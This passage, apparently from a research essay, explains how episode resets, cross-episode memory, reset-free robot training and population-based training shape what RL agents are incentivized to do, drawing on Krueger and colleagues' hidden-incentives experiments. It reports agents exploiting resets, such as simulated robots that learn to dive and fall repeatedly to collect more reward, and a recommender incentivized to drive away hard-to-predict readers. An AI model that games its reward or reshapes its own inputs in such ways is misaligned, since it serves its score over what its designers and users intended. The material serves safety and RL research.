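The software never cleared this record at a reset. It kept the most recent steps and dropped the oldest as new ones came in. Information from dropped steps could persist indirectly. If the agent found the goal in episode 2 and returned to it in every later episode, the record still showed it reaching the goal long after the steps from episode 2 had been dropped.

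Neither stage of training, however, rewarded actions for helping in a later episode. The transformer was trained only to predict the next action, and in the original algorithm the return stopped at the end of each episode. Any exploration that helped later was therefore presumably copied from the random exploration in the records.

### Memories that outlast every trial

A few classical agents kept a memory that no reset cleared and used it to choose actions. *Continuous Episodic Control* (2022) distinguishes these agents from others that use a memory of past episodes only to guide weight updates. An early example, model-free episodic control, kept a table of the highest return that had ever followed each action in each state. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) describes this approach as designed for almost deterministic environments. In a game with a lot of chance, the table would keep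 a lucky return as though the agent could repeat it.

*Neural Episodic Control* (2017) describes a more flexible version. A neural network turns the screen into a short list of numbers, called a key, and the agent has a separate memory of keys and values for each action. To estimate the value of an action, it looks up the stored keys nearest to the current one and averages their values. Each entry's weight in the average is proportional to

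1/(d² + δ)

where d is the distance between the two keys and δ is a small constant. Suppose the two nearest entries have squared distances of 1 and 3 and values of 10 and 2, and δ is small enough to ignore. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimate is 8. The agent then adds the current key and its value to the memory. According to *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018), when the memory is full a new entry replaces the one that lookups have gone longest without using.

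This agent can make different choices after identical histories because its policy, π(a | hₜ, M), also depends on the memory's content M, which comes from earlier games. Two copies with the same network weights can act differently on the first screen because one found a good move there in an earlier game. The software never clears the memory after a trial.

The memory carries over from one game to the next, but each value in it estimates the return within a single game. It can store that an action led to 10 points, but it has no entry for how that action affected the next game. The agent also has no information about which game it is playing.

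Exploration bonuses divide up memory differently. *Never Give Up* (2020), which introduced the DeepMind agent that Agent57 extended, describes a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations with two parts. One compares the current situation with those earlier in the same game. The software erases this memory at the start of each game, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, so the agent earns the bonus again for returning to a room it has visited in many previous games. The other part measures novelty over the whole of training and shrinks slowly as a situation becomes familiar. It multiplies the first:

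bonus = novelty in this game × lifelong novelty factor

The factor lies between 1 and a fixed maximum. A room that the agent has entered in 10,000 games has a factor near 1, and a room it has never entered has a much higher one.

The network also receives the previous step's bonus as an input, so the policy gets a little information about earlier games while it acts. A small bonus for a room that the agent has not yet entered in this game suggests that it entered the room in earlier ones. But training does not reward the agent for saving new rooms for later games. Visiting a new room lowers the bonus for later visits, including those in later games, and the return omits any loss after the current game ends.

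The controller in Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues' Agent57 also carries information across games. It chooses a discount factor and exploration weight based on the last 160 games, although it makes half its choices at random to keep testing the alternatives. The network receives the chosen setting as an input, and because there are only 32 settings, the controller can pass on at most five bits of information about those 160 games. The controller does not account for how a game affects later ones. Slower outer loops, such as population-based training, also compare results over many games, but they select between whole learners.

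Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber's AI laboratory introduced in 2019, saved the state of the environment itself. It kept an archive of emulator states from different places in a game, loaded one of them, explored from there with random actions, and added any new places it reached to the archive. The next run could therefore start from a room that an earlier run had discovered, which breaks the rule that a starting state does not depend on earlier episodes.

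This phase had no trained policy that could learn to exploit the link between episodes. The archive kept each room that random moves discovered, but those moves got no credit for later runs that started there. A second phase then trained a neural network to reproduce the best routes reliably. The finished agent played from the normal start of the game without the archive, so episodes were linked only while the archive was growing.

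### Newer agents with memory across episodes

Since 2025, much of the work on this kind of memory has moved to agents built on language models, which can keep a written record of earlier attempts. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, distinguishes in-episode memory, which summarises earlier steps of the current task, from cross-episode memory, which keeps reusable lessons from previous tasks and drops details that no longer apply. Keeping such details can hurt performance. In the physics test with the robot hand, the policy did worse with an accurate memory of the wrong cube than with no memory.

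The simplest method is to keep the full transcript of all earlier episodes. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), that transcript stays in the language model's input. The environment resets after each episode but its rules stay the same, and the model's weights do not change during the test. This is the same arrangement as RL², with a transcript in place of the hidden state, and the trial again ends after a fixed number of episodes.

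A transcript becomes expensive as it grows, so other designs compress it. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent that reduces each finished episode to a single summary vector. In its simpler version, the agent mixes a running average of these summaries with its representation of the current episode:

z = αc + (1 − α)h

Here c is the average from earlier episodes, h is the current representation and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. Setting α to 0 gives a classical agent, whose actions depend only on the current episode. The running average needs almost no storage, but the agent cannot retrieve a particular episode from it. The default version therefore stores the summaries separately and retrieves those relevant to the current situation. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) extends the line of work that began with model-free episodic control by adding a language model that describes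 the situations the agent stores.

Robots have begun to use such memories too. *VLRLA* (2026) reports a test in which a robot has to put a power adapter into "the plate", with a green plate and a yellow plate on the table. The instruction does not specify which plate, and the robot receives only a reward of 1 or 0 after each episode. A guess is right half the time, while a robot that made full use of the first result could choose correctly from the second episode on. Over 44 runs, the average success rate rose steadily after the first episode instead of jumping straight to its highest level, so either the policy did not always choose the right plate after one result or it sometimes failed to place the adapter.

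In these designs, a memory can last for as many episodes as the software allows, and designers can choose separately how far the reward signal reaches. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes methods that use reinforcement learning to decide which memories an agent should keep, revise or retrieve, based on rewards from later episodes. An agent trained this way is rewarded for writing a note in one episode that helps in a later one. Its incentivized episode extends to the last reward that can change how it writes notes, even if the environment resets many times before then.

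## What happens when the episode boundary is removed

Researchers can remove an episode boundary by no longer returning the environment to a starting state, or they can keep the reset and let the learning target include the rewards that come after it. On the five squares, the second change alone made the agent give up a coin to start the next game sooner. Researchers have since tried both changes on neural-network agents, mostly in simulated robot control.

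### Robots that nobody resets

Wan and colleagues built five tasks with no resets. In Swimmer, a snake-like robot swims forward. In HumanoidStandup, a humanoid tries to stand up from the ground. In Reacher, an arm reaches for a target that moves every 50 steps, and in Pusher, an arm pushes an object that jumps to a new place every 100 steps. In SpecialAnt, a four-legged robot runs, and its joints are looser than usual so that it can right itself after flipping over. Apart from a few transient states, each robot can in principle get from any position to any other. Hopper does not meet this condition because it cannot get up after falling.

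DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO each had ten training runs per task, with 3 million steps per run. All four did reasonably well on Pusher. On Reacher, TD3 and SAC learned decent policies in most runs, PPO mostly missed the targets, and DDPG learned a decent policy but then collapsed in half its runs. On the other three tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs.

To measure the effect of the missing resets, the study included versions in which the robot jumps back to a starting position at random, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table gives the percentage gain in final reward rate from the best of these versions, with a random policy's reward rate counted as zero.

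| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Reacher | worse than random without resets | 0.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Pusher | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| SpecialAnt | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |

A gain of 1,384 per cent means that SAC's lead over a random policy was about 15 times as large with resets. Wan and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant overall, and they highlight those of DDPG, TD3 and SAC on Swimmer. The comparison slightly favours resets because it uses the best of three versions with resets and only one version without. The largest percentages also reflect how little the agents learned without resets.

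Plots of the robots' positions suggested two reasons for the gains. On HumanoidStandup, the DDPG agent spent long periods in almost the same low position. It could have escaped, but its exploration was too weak to find a way out, and a random reset would have moved it elsewhere. On Swimmer, the agent covered too wide a range of states. With TD3, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, within a million steps. Each new angle was an unfamiliar input to the network, even though the robot's posture repeats with every turn. Resets kept the angle near zero, which left the agent fewer states to learn about.

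Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation by converting the angles to values between −π and π, without adding resets or changing the physics. This improved DDPG by 1,608 per cent, TD3 by 347 per cent and SAC by 1,027 per cent. Much of the benefit of resetting the swimmer had therefore come from masking a problem with how the angles were represented.

An earlier experiment points to a third reason, in the learning target. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, with resets as often as every 1,000 steps or as rarely as every 200,000. Performance fell sharply as resets became rarer. The cheetah runs on an endless plane, so rare resets should not have hurt it. The researchers attributed the drop to bootstrapping, because the chain of estimates had grown up to 200 times longer. When they set the future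 value to zero at every thousandth step while the cheetah kept running, it learned well again.

The same correction did not solve the problem for the fish, which has to swim to a goal. Without a reset to move it, the fish must get away from the goal by itself before it can practise reaching it again.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, studied a similar failure on their own version of Reacher. The target moves only when the fingertip has reached it and almost stopped, and each success earns 100 points. When the software reset the arm every 50 steps, SAC learned the task. Without these timed resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm often stood still or jammed against its joint limit. In Wan and colleagues' Reacher, the target moved every 50 steps whether or not the arm had reached it, which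 may be why SAC's performance dropped so little there.

The cause seems to be exploration. When the researchers replaced an agent's value function with a new random one at every step, the agent kept finding targets, but an agent with a single fixed random value function found none in the second half of the run. According to the 2025 version, the value estimates differed too much between states, so the policy overcommitted to a few of them. In the abstract of the August 2026 version, Farrahi and Mahmood instead attribute the problem to a value function that changes too slowly.

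Two changes recovered the lost performance. One normalised the signals inside the value network, and the other made the policy more random whenever the average reward had stopped rising. On a real robot arm, with one run per method, only the second worked. However, SAC learned without timed resets on five other simulated tasks with sparse rewards, so resets are not always necessary.

### Counting the rewards after a fall

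Farrahi and Mahmood also ran SAC with all the usual resets but bootstrapped through those that follow a fall. They recorded each fall as an ordinary transition from the position just before it to the standing position just after the reset, rather than as a transition to a terminal state. They also subtracted a running average of the reward, as in reward centering.

Hopper earns 1 point for every step on which it has not fallen, plus its forward speed, minus a small cost for large actions. After a million steps, most agents trained across the reset earned more reward per step than the standard agents. But between resets they collected less than the roughly 1,000 points Hopper gets for standing still through a full episode. They had learned to dive forward and fall, then dive again after the reset.

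An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might choose to fall repeatedly. Suppose hopping earns 3 points a step indefinitely, while a dive earns 3.5 points a step for 20 steps and ends in a fall. With γ = 0.99, hopping is worth 300 points. A dive is worth only 64 points if the target stops at the fall, so the agent hops. If the target continues into the next start, repeated diving is worth 350 points, so the agent dives. A penalty of P points per fall would then lower the average reward from diving by P/20 a step. Ignoring discounting, any penalty above 10 points makes hopping better.

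Farrahi and Mahmood subtracted 500 points for each fall and removed the constant reward of 1 point per step. The agent then hopped as well as one trained in the standard way. They describe the original reward function as faulty, but it had been adequate for years because an agent that fell lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Once rewards counted across the reset, the designers had to penalize falls explicitly.

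Reacher's reward had to change for a similar reason. The original task penalises distance from the target at every step, so if the target moves whenever the agent reaches it, the agent does better by hovering just short of it.

Wan and colleagues made the same kind of change on a larger scale. They removed the step limit from five robot tasks, kept the reset after a fall or a flip, and charged 10 points for each. One set of agents learned to increase reward only up to the next reset, while the other set counted later rewards too. Both then ran for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. These are the averages for SAC:

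| Robot | Reward per step, later rewards counted | Reward per step, training stopped at the reset | Resets, later rewards counted | Resets, training stopped at the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |

The humanoid fell about once every 61 steps when later rewards counted, and almost never when they did not. The penalties for falling came to about 0.16 points per step, but its reward rate was 1.85 points higher than when later rewards did not count. Across all four algorithms, the agents that counted later rewards had the higher average reward in 16 of 20 cases and more resets in 13, though some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The comparison is also tilted towards these agents, because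 it scores both groups on the goal that only they trained for.

The pattern was similar in six Atari games, where the agents lost 1 point for each life lost and the game restarted after the last life. DQN's rewards were −1, 0 or 1, regardless of the game's own score. In Seaquest, it earned 0.085 points per step when it counted rewards from later games and 0.046 when it did not. Counting them also led it to go through 25 games in 10,000 steps instead of 11. A player who cares only about the current game should protect the last life, but one who will immediately get a new game can take more risks.

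The extra falls were not always necessary. Wan and colleagues retrained the robots with penalties of 1 and 100 points, which they excluded when comparing scores. With the larger penalty, the SAC humanoid reset twice instead of 215 times, and its reward rate hardly changed (7.61 against 7.64). The TD3 humanoid reset 5 times instead of 275, and its reward rate rose from 6.21 to 7.78. The agents had learned to use the reset without finding the best policy available, and some apparently used it because it was easier than balancing. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the penalty as both part of the task and a setting to tune.

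### A reset under the agent's control

In a continuing task, a designer can also let the agent decide when to reset. Wan and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gets caught in cables and asks someone to put it back on its charging dock. They added one output to the policy, the probability of resetting at each step, and removed the automatic resets from the same five robot tasks.

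Letting the agent choose when to reset made exploration harder. A random policy resets on about half of all steps and never gets far from the start, so the researchers had to bias the early random actions towards low reset probabilities and reduce the later exploration noise on the reset output. The trained agents often matched those with automatic resets, and PPO did better without automatic resets on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Humanoid, every algorithm did considerably worse. The DDPG agent reset about 3,120 times in 10,000 steps and scored 4.10 points per step, less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions scored with automatic resets. Automatic resets had also, in effect, signalled which positions were hopeless, and the agent now had to learn this for itself.

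Giving more weight to distant rewards did not help these agents either. When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on Humanoid with automatic resets, each algorithm's lead over a random policy shrank by 42 to 75 per cent. Adding 100 to every reward did more damage, leaving three of the four algorithms worse than random on Humanoid. This change doesn't affect which policy is best in a continuing task, because it raises every policy's average reward by 100. Reward centering removed the harm from the added constant.

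### Robots that undo their own work

Researchers who train physical robots wanted to remove resets because a person often has to perform them. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy earns reward for returning the robot and its objects to roughly the starting state.

Before each forward action, the software also checks the reset policy's value estimate for it. If resetting earns 1 on success and 0 otherwise, this estimate is roughly the probability of a successful reset. When the estimate is too low, the software blocks the action and switches to the reset policy. A person steps in only if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row.

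In simulation, a robot that pushes a puck reached the same final reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A cheetah running near a cliff scored higher than with ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many manual resets. The forward policy still receives only the ordinary task reward, so it isn't rewarded for leaving the puck where it is easy to fetch. The method links one attempt to the next through the veto and through a second policy with its own reward.

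Eysenbach and colleagues also showed why letting one policy run on does not work. In a task where the robot swings a ball into a cup, the single policy earned full reward by keeping the ball there after catching it once. It therefore never practised the catch, and it failed when a test began with the ball hanging below the cup. Keeping the ball in the cup is correct for a continuing task that gives a point for every step the ball stays there, but it does not produce the skill the designers wanted.

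Sharma and colleagues turned this line of work into a benchmark called EARL. They sample a starting state once, let the agent run, and judge it in one of two ways. Deployment evaluation tests the learned policy from fresh starts, while continuing evaluation counts the reward that the agent collects over its whole life. In practice they still reset the environment every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. On three tasks where 1 is a perfect score, deployment evaluation gave these averages over five runs:

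| Method | Mug to a target | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and reset policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Task policy and a policy that perturbs the scene | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The single policy that never learned to close the door from a fresh start did well on the same task under continuing evaluation, because it earned reward for every step the door stayed shut. Resets kept the other agents near the starting states and the goals. Without resets, the peg got stuck around the goal box, and a four-legged robot wandered far from where it should have been practising. But where learning without frequent resets did work, the policies were more robust. In the mug task, starting from arbitrary positions cut the score of the agent with frequent resets by 37 per cent, compared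 with 14 per cent for the forward-and-reset pair.

Later methods summarised by Farrahi and Mahmood include sequences of related tasks in which each task starts where the previous one ended, and learned models of the environment used to pick goals worth exploring. The problem has not gone away. The subtitle of *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) refers to a "reset-free RL cliff". *CRONOS* (2026) reports that resetting the scene less often directly lowers learning efficiency for robots that practise one task after another. One of its partial remedies is to return only the arm to its standard pose between tasks, which needs no human help, and leave the objects where they are.

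### The case for dropping episodes

Some researchers think the difficulty of tasks without episode boundaries is a reason to study them. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, point out that simulated robot tasks have no natural end and that an Atari agent could keep starting new games indefinitely. They tuned DQN's settings on only the first 1 per cent of a 10-million-step run, as a designer would have to do for a machine with an unknown working life. DQN's performance collapsed after the tuning period in both tasks they tried.

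Bowling and Elelimy argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that episodic benchmarks sustain research habits that suit continual learning badly. Episodes let researchers estimate a policy's expected return by running it many times from the same start, which encourages them to look for one optimal policy, finish training and then test it. In the real world an agent cannot return to an earlier state, and one that is supposed to keep learning should not have a fixed optimal policy to reach.

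In place of expected return they propose hindsight rationality. Take the agent's actual history up to time t. Let Gₜ be the discounted reward the agent can expect over the next H steps from there, and let G′ₜ be the figure if a fixed rule had modified its choice of policy, for example by always substituting policy π. The regret for that rule is

ρ = (1/T) Σ (G′ₜ − Gₜ)

where the sum runs over the T moments of the agent's life so far. An agent is hindsight rational if this regret goes to zero for every rule in a chosen set. The measure needs no resets, because each moment of the agent's life serves as a new starting point.

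Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure cannot rank two agents, because each meets different situations. This matters when an agent damages its own surroundings. If a robot wedges its blocks into corners early on, the measure later compares it only with alternatives that face the same wedged blocks, and the damage counts against it only for the H steps after each push. Their argument also does not apply to all episodic training. A designer who wants a program to win single games of chess loses nothing by training it on single games.

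### Whether the boundary or the agent was the limit

Wan and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence that the episode boundary kept simple agents from exploiting resets. The two groups had the same tasks, algorithms and amount of training, and differed only in whether rewards after a reset counted. Both were capable of exploiting resets, but on Humanoid the agents that had to ignore those rewards rarely fell, while the agents that counted them fell constantly.

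The agents learned to exploit the reset without any memory of earlier falls or any input that marked a reset. Their value functions learned the transition from the position just before a fall to a standing position in the same way as the transition from one stride to the next. A Hopper does not need to represent episodes to learn the dive, so the dive is not a sign of a beyond-episode goal. In Carlsmith's terms, the researchers lengthened the incentivized episode, and the agents learned to collect reward within the longer span.

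Capacity did limit how far past a reset the agents could look. With γ = 0.99 and a fall every 61 steps, a reward one fall ahead keeps 54 per cent of its weight, and a reward five falls ahead keeps 5 per cent. Raising γ to extend that reach usually made the agents worse, and several failed outright without resets. Removing the boundary therefore let a classical agent take account of rewards in the next episode or two, but it would have needed better learning algorithms to look much further.

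As on the five squares, the falling robots could bring the next episode forward, but they had no way to make it easier.

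## Experiments on whether training rewards helping later episodes

The robots that learned to dive had a learning target that included the rewards after a reset. Leaving those rewards out does not guarantee that an agent will ignore later episodes, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, mainly with a game simple enough to work out by hand. They and Shane Legg presented an earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019.

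"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is about the risk that algorithms will change their own future inputs, which it calls auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Its experiments examine what training does when no reset stops such effects.

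### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If designers judge the robot that sometimes wedges a block into a corner of its tray by its total score over all attempts, there is an incentive to keep the blocks free. The training algorithm hides this incentive if it counts only the rewards within each attempt, and reveals it if it counts rewards across attempts. Even then, the robot might not pursue it, perhaps because its camera is too coarse to show the corner.

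It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden from a learner, since a small network, too little data or bad luck could also keep the learner from pursuing it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built what they call unit tests, tiny problems in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A game against the previous move

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own last move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before:

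| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −1/2, so there is an incentive to cooperate. Cooperation would be the better choice for any discount factor γ above 1/2.

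The researchers set γ = 0, so each step is its own incentivized episode, and within it defecting always gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating. Nothing resets between steps, so each action determines whether the next step starts in a better or worse state. The agent receives no input, not even its last move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. The designers want a short-sighted agent, so an agent that defects passes and one that mostly cooperates fails.

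The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, passed. Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates now and q the probability that it cooperated at the last step. The expected reward is

q − p/2 − 1/2

With γ = 0, the update responds to the effect of p on this reward with q held fixed. Raising p then lowers the reward by half the increase in p, so training lowers p. Over a long run with a fixed policy, however, q equals p and the average reward is (p − 1)/2, so raising p increases the average reward by the same amount. Training therefore lowers the long-run average reward. In the experiments, agents trained this way almost never ended up cooperating.

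### How Q-learning came to cooperate

When Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 and 10 per cent random exploration, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in 3 of 5 runs. This happened even though the algorithm looks just as short-sighted, because its estimate for each action is the average reward that came with it.

A random move picks either action with equal probability, so the agent departs from its favoured action on 5 per cent of steps. The average rewards then depend on which action it currently favours:

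| Favoured action | Chance that the last move was to cooperate | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 5% | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Cooperate | 95% | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Defecting gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating in both rows, but the agent cannot see which row it is in, and its estimates average over its whole history. It mostly defects while it favours defecting, which pulls its estimate for defecting towards −0.45. It mostly cooperates while it favours cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating stays near −0.05. Cooperating therefore looks better to the agent.

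The agent's behavior does not settle permanently. During a cooperative spell, an occasional random defection usually earns 1/2, and after enough of these the estimate for defecting exceeds the estimate for cooperating, so the agent starts to defect. Its first defection earns 1/2, but the following ones earn −1/2, and the estimate for defecting soon drops back. The agent then resumes cooperating, earning −1 on the first move.

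In the cooperating runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07. The table also roughly accounts for the 80 to 90 per cent cooperation rate. For its defections to average −0.07, the agent has to favour cooperation about 93 per cent of the time, ignoring the steps on which it switches. With random moves included, it cooperates on about 89 per cent of steps.

No update gives a cooperative move credit for the better reward that follows it. The agent scores well when it cooperates because it was probably also cooperating just before. REINFORCE avoids this mistake because it doesn't keep running averages that mix rewards from different periods.

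The result depended on how the agent was initialised, though. The researchers gave it one invented memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −0.5, and set its starting state to "cooperated". Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs produced mostly cooperative agents, though the behaviour then lasted through runs of 50,000 steps. In the other runs, the estimates ended near −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. An agent that nearly always defects cooperates only occasionally, almost always right after a defection, when cooperating earns −1, so it never learns what reward regular cooperation would bring.

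Q-learning can fail the test, but the failure depends on a favourable start in a game with two actions and no inputs. An agent that could see its last move would keep separate estimates for the two rows, and defecting would have the higher estimate in each.

### Selecting between whole learners

The more robust failures came from adding an outer loop. Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, trains many learners side by side and repeats three operations after every interval of T ordinary training steps:

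1. Score each learner.
2. Overwrite the weights and settings of the worst 20 per cent with copies from the best 20 per cent.
3. Change every learner's settings a little at random, leaving the weights alone.

Designers mainly use it to tune settings during training, but the second operation also selects weights directly, so it can spread a behaviour that the inner updates would never have produced.

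In the prisoner's dilemma test, the inner loop was still REINFORCE with γ = 0. The outer loop tuned the learning rate, from initial values between 0.01 and 1, and scored each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more cooperation, and agents from large populations often failed the test. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate often, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner before the inner updates move it back towards defecting.

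Surprisingly, cooperation also spread when T was 1. A score that covers a single step cannot measure what a move does for the next one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop picks up the same correlation as Q-learning, and they give the start of an example with five learners, each playing in its own copy of the game, and no inner updates. All five have been cooperating when learner 1 switches to defecting. Following the rules further than they do, with at most one learner replaced after each step, gives this:

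| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 2 over learner 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
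| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |

From step 7 on, everyone cooperates again. A defector gains for one step, then is penalized for its earlier defection while the others keep earning 0. The outer loop only has to compare learners that experience the results of their own earlier moves, and it never looks ahead.

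To separate this effect from genuine selection for later reward, the researchers replaced the outer loop with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to raise the total reward over the last T steps. This outer loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. If the policy stays fixed over the interval, the starting state comes from before it, and the expected total changes with the probability of cooperating at a rate of

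(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

This is −1/2 for T = 1, zero for T = 2, 4 for T = 10 and 49 for T = 100. The first cooperative move lowers reward by 1/2 and the last one brings no benefit within the interval, so short intervals give agents little reason to cooperate. In the experiments, agents cooperated more with T = 100 than with T = 10. Here the outer loop does reward agents for helping their successors, even though the inner loop keeps training them not to.

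### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step, so another learner gets the state it leaves behind. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

In the five-learner example, this reverses the result. Learner 1 defects and moves into a copy where another learner has just cooperated, so its second defection also earns 1/2. The cooperator that takes over learner 1's old copy gets −1, and the outer loop overwrites that learner. If each learner keeps moving to the next copy, all five defect by step 7. Cooperation now helps a learner that the cooperator competes against in the next round of selection.

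In most of the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to about the level without an outer loop. It prevented cooperation in all 30 Q-learning runs. With only 10 learners and T = 1, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative.

A reset erases the consequences of an action, so there is no benefit for any selection process to act on. Context swapping instead leaves those consequences in the environment, where they affect another learner.

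### Predictions and news readers

The same pattern appeared outside reinforcement learning. In a second unit test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so predicting 0 for both always minimizes its expected squared error at the current step. If its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, however, the first number has no randomness at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error but removes the variance of the first number from the next one, which lowers the total error over time if that variance exceeds 0.25. With ordinary training, the program did not learn to make this trade. With population-based training, it often learned to make the worse prediction to make later ones easier.

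An experiment with a toy news recommender gave a less clear result. A small neural network chose an article for each reader, whose interest in the article's topic then grew. Readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The experiment compared training with and without population-based training, which used 20 recommenders scored on accuracy at intervals of 10 steps. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

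Some of that shift would happen with any accurate recommender because it is built into the simulation. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the population-trained ones caused more shift only above 60 per cent accuracy, and less at low accuracy. They think this suggests that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. Context swapping did not help here, so its success in the small games is weak evidence of how well it would work in a richer environment.

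### Game agents trained in populations

DeepMind also trained populations of agents to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game and, with AlphaStar, the strategy game StarCraft II. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) used a decentralised form of population-based training to teach simulated robot hands to regrasp, throw and turn objects. An outer loop of this kind can compare learners over many episodes, which is longer than any single return covers.

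With a hard reset between games, scoring agents over many games instead of one doesn't change which policy wins. If an agent's weights stay fixed while it plays K games against a fixed set of opponents, its expected total is K × J(π), where J(π) is its expected return from one game. The policy with the highest expected total over 1,000 games is therefore the one with the highest expected return in a single game. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, there is no incentive to leave a better position for the next game, so even a very powerful outer loop has none to reveal.

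This depends on the outer loop scoring agents per game. In the earlier Hopper example, hopping earned 3 points a step, and diving earned 3.5 a step for 20 steps before the fall. In a trial of up to 1,000 steps, the hopping agent scores 3,000 and the diving agent 70. If the outer loop measured reward per step instead, and resets took no time, it would favour the diving agent, even if every inner update counted rewards only up to the fall.

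An agent's weights carry over between games, so an agent that gives up some points to explore may learn faster and score higher later. An outer loop with a long enough interval would keep such an agent. Designers want this effect, and it is one reason to tune exploration settings with an outer loop.

Opponents are a less obvious link between episodes. When the agents in a population play each other and all of them are still learning, a reset restores the map but doesn't erase what the opponents have learned. An agent that rarely used its best tactic might face opponents less prepared for it later. An outer loop could in principle select for this, but the pressure would probably be very weak, because each agent is only one of many opponents, and an agent that holds back a winning tactic wins less often, which lowers its score in the outer loop.

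### Later versions of the test

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. Since then, most follow-up work has used the idea to reason about more capable systems.

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes a game with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it every time. The post argues that a sophisticated agent might still refrain, by reasoning that the agent in the previous episode thinks the same way and so probably refrained too. The same correlation misled Q-learning, but through averaging instead of reasoning. One reader objected that an action changing the reward in a later episode is very strange. The reply was that the example deliberately breaks the independence of episodes, because the hidden incentive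 could not show up otherwise.

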